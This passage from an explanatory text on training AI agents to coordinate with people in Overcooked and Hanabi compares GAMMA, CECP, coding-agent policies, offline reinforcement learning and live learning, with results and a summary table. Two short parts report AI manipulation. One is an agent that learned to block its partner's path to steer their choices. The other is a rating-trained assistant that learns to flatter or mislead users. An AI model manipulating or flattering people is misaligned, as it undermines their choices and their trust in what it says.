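| GAMMA, from that group's games | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP group | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, from that group's games | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, from human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
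| GAMMA-HA, from MEP and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, though the gain over MEP in Counter Circuit could easily be due to chance (p = .64). With human games alone, it helped in one kitchen and seemed to hurt in the other.

GAMMA-HA did best in both kitchens. It beat the best method without GAMMA by about 20% in Counter Circuit, but by only 9% in the two-ingredient kitchen, where the difference wasn't significant (p = .43). Liang and colleagues report these gains as 60% and 43%, which doesn't match their scores. Some of their p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which suggests that the test treated many observations from the same person as independent, so the smaller differences may be less certain than they look.

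The clone-trained agent scored at least twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent, reversing the 2021 result. Liang and colleagues had more human data, and their Fictitious Co-Play group had 8 separately trained partners instead of 32. Group size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, since training with 8 partners worked only slightly less well than training with 32 in Strouse and colleagues' test with a proxy. Whether human data are worth collecting seems to depend on the kitchen, the amount of data and how well developers train the artificial partners.

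GAMMA still depends on what is in its recorded games. The CoMeDi partners never learned to use tomatoes, so the generated partners didn't either, and the resulting agent did poorly with people in the two-ingredient kitchen.

### Varying the kitchens as well

Zhang and colleagues reported the strongest newer result with people in November 2026. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains six self-play partners across many varied computer-generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. It then trains a new agent with these partners for three billion timesteps, again in varied kitchens.

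While learning to earn reward, the agent also learns to predict the next state of the game. Doing this well requires anticipating its partner's move, so the agent learns a kind of implicit human model, although it has never seen a person play. It later predicted participants' movements better than chance. With a poorly trained partner, it preferred to finish filling one pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking, instead of relying on its partner to fill the nearer one.

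In the user study, 73 people each played with six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The CECP agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It did this even though it had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. The study didn't include GAMMA or a clone-trained agent, so we can't tell from it whether human recordings would have helped further.

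Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) also used no group of partners in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They gave language models up to two hours to write the agent's policy as a computer program, test it with copies of itself and revise it. They then paired programs from separate runs in six kitchens from a newer version of *Overcooked*. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 130 to 218 points, depending on the kitchen, compared with 1 to 46 for Fictitious Co-Play.

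In Hanabi, the researchers gave the models a written guide to human players' conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 20.3 points with a bot that follows those conventions, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. The researchers also trained neural networks by self-play while encouraging them to match such a program's moves. The best of these networks averaged 21.8 points with bots trained on human games, compared with 19.7 for the best earlier method.

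No people took part in these tests. Strictly speaking, the approach still uses human data, since language models learn from human writing. It replaces recordings of the task with general knowledge, which may include how people usually coordinate.

### Learning directly from recordings

Developers can instead keep the human data and leave out the human model. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns the agent's policy from a fixed set of recordings, without the agent interacting with its environment during training. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) applied this method to recordings of people playing *Overcooked* together.

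Each record contains a situation s, one player's action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. The other player's response is already part of s′, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate model to predict it. The algorithm learns the value of each action with the same basic update as in the Hanabi experiment, which adds the reward to γ times the value of the best next action.

This can combine parts of different recordings. Suppose a player in one game absent-mindedly leaves a plate on the counter beside their partner, and the team scores nothing from it. In another game, a player finds a plate nearby, picks it up and serves a soup for 20 points. If the agent learns from the second recording that the situation with the nearby plate has a value of 20, then with γ = 0.9 it learns from the first that putting the plate there has a value of 18. The agent can therefore learn to pass plates even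 though nobody in the recordings did so on purpose.

The danger is that the highest value may belong to an action that nobody tried. Its value is then a guess, and the algorithm favours guesses that are too high, much as a planner exploits errors in a human model. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

penalty = α · [log Σ over a of exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action)]

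Here α sets the strength of the penalty. If the recorded action has a value of 10, the bracket is about 4.02 when the only alternative has a value of 14, but only about 0.02 when the alternative has a value of 6. The penalty therefore mainly lowers the values of unrecorded actions that look better than what people did. Like the methods that keep planning near human behaviour, it can discourage good actions that are missing from the data.

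### What the agent learned to do to people

In the first experiment, Hong and colleagues changed the scoring so that people's usual habits became inefficient. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human player delivered it. The 25 training recordings came from people playing under other rules. In five of the recordings, one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to the counters, which made the situations more varied.

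Ten people then played with the agents, for a total of 30 games with each method in each kitchen. The agent trained by offline reinforcement learning scored higher than behaviour cloning and Fictitious Co-Play. In one game it left a plate near its partner, who put down an onion and served the soup. The researchers checked that this strategy didn't appear in the recordings.

In a second experiment, tomato soup earned double, but the agent's partner didn't know that. The researchers added a network that estimates the partner's current strategy from the last few moves and passes it to the agent. The agent learned to block the way to the onions when its partner headed for them, and to return to its own work when the partner switched to tomatoes. It scored higher than versions without the strategy estimate. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the methods did about equally well,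 which suggests the advantage came from changing people's behaviour.

Hong and colleagues also found that teams earned much more in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100, which they took as a sign of improving coordination. This is weaker evidence, because every game starts with empty pots and nobody can deliver a soup until the first one has cooked.

Blocking someone's way is harmless in a game, but people may not want a kitchen robot to do it. Hong and colleagues say that influence can help or harm, since an agent with the wrong objective would steer people towards worse results. Leaving out the explicit human model doesn't prevent this, because the agent's learned value estimates still reflect how people react.

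Training without a human model doesn't solve the coverage problem either. The algorithm can join pieces of different recordings, but it needs examples of all the pieces. If nobody in the recordings had picked up a nearby plate, the agent couldn't learn from them to leave one there. Testing is also harder, because the developer has no human model to test the finished agent with before it meets people, unless they build one just for that purpose.

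### Learning from live use

An agent could avoid gaps in the recordings by learning from the people who use it. The data would then always be real human responses to the current agent. But the agent could need a lot of practice with people. Strouse and colleagues trained their agent for a billion timesteps, and at 300 timesteps a minute, one person would have to play without a break for more than six years to provide that much.

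Live learning is more practical when an already capable agent needs only small adjustments and its mistakes do little harm. A chat assistant with many users may meet both conditions, but if it learns from their ratings, it can learn to flatter or mislead them.

The table compares the main variants with a pipeline that collects data once and trains against one human model.

| Variant | What it needs | Failure it removes | Failure it keeps |
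|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated collection | People willing to use early versions, and new training in each round | Missing data on situations the current agent creates | No data on actions the agent never tries, and outdated records if people change |
| Fictitious Co-Play | A simulator, a known reward and many artificial partners | Dependence on a few recordings or on one partner's habits | Poor help for people who want something other than the reward |
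| GAMMA | A simulator, a known reward, and games by people or artificial partners | Gaps between the styles of individual partners | No practice with styles far from those in the games |
| CECP | The same as Fictitious Co-Play, plus a way to generate new environments | Dependence on one familiar environment | Poor help for people whose goals differ from the partners' |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Recordings that include rewards and every part of a good strategy | Errors from a separate human model | Gaps in the recordings, and unwanted influence on people |
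| Learning from live use | A great deal of people's time, and tasks where mistakes are cheap | The difference between practice partners and real people | Harm from early mistakes, and rewards for manipulating users |
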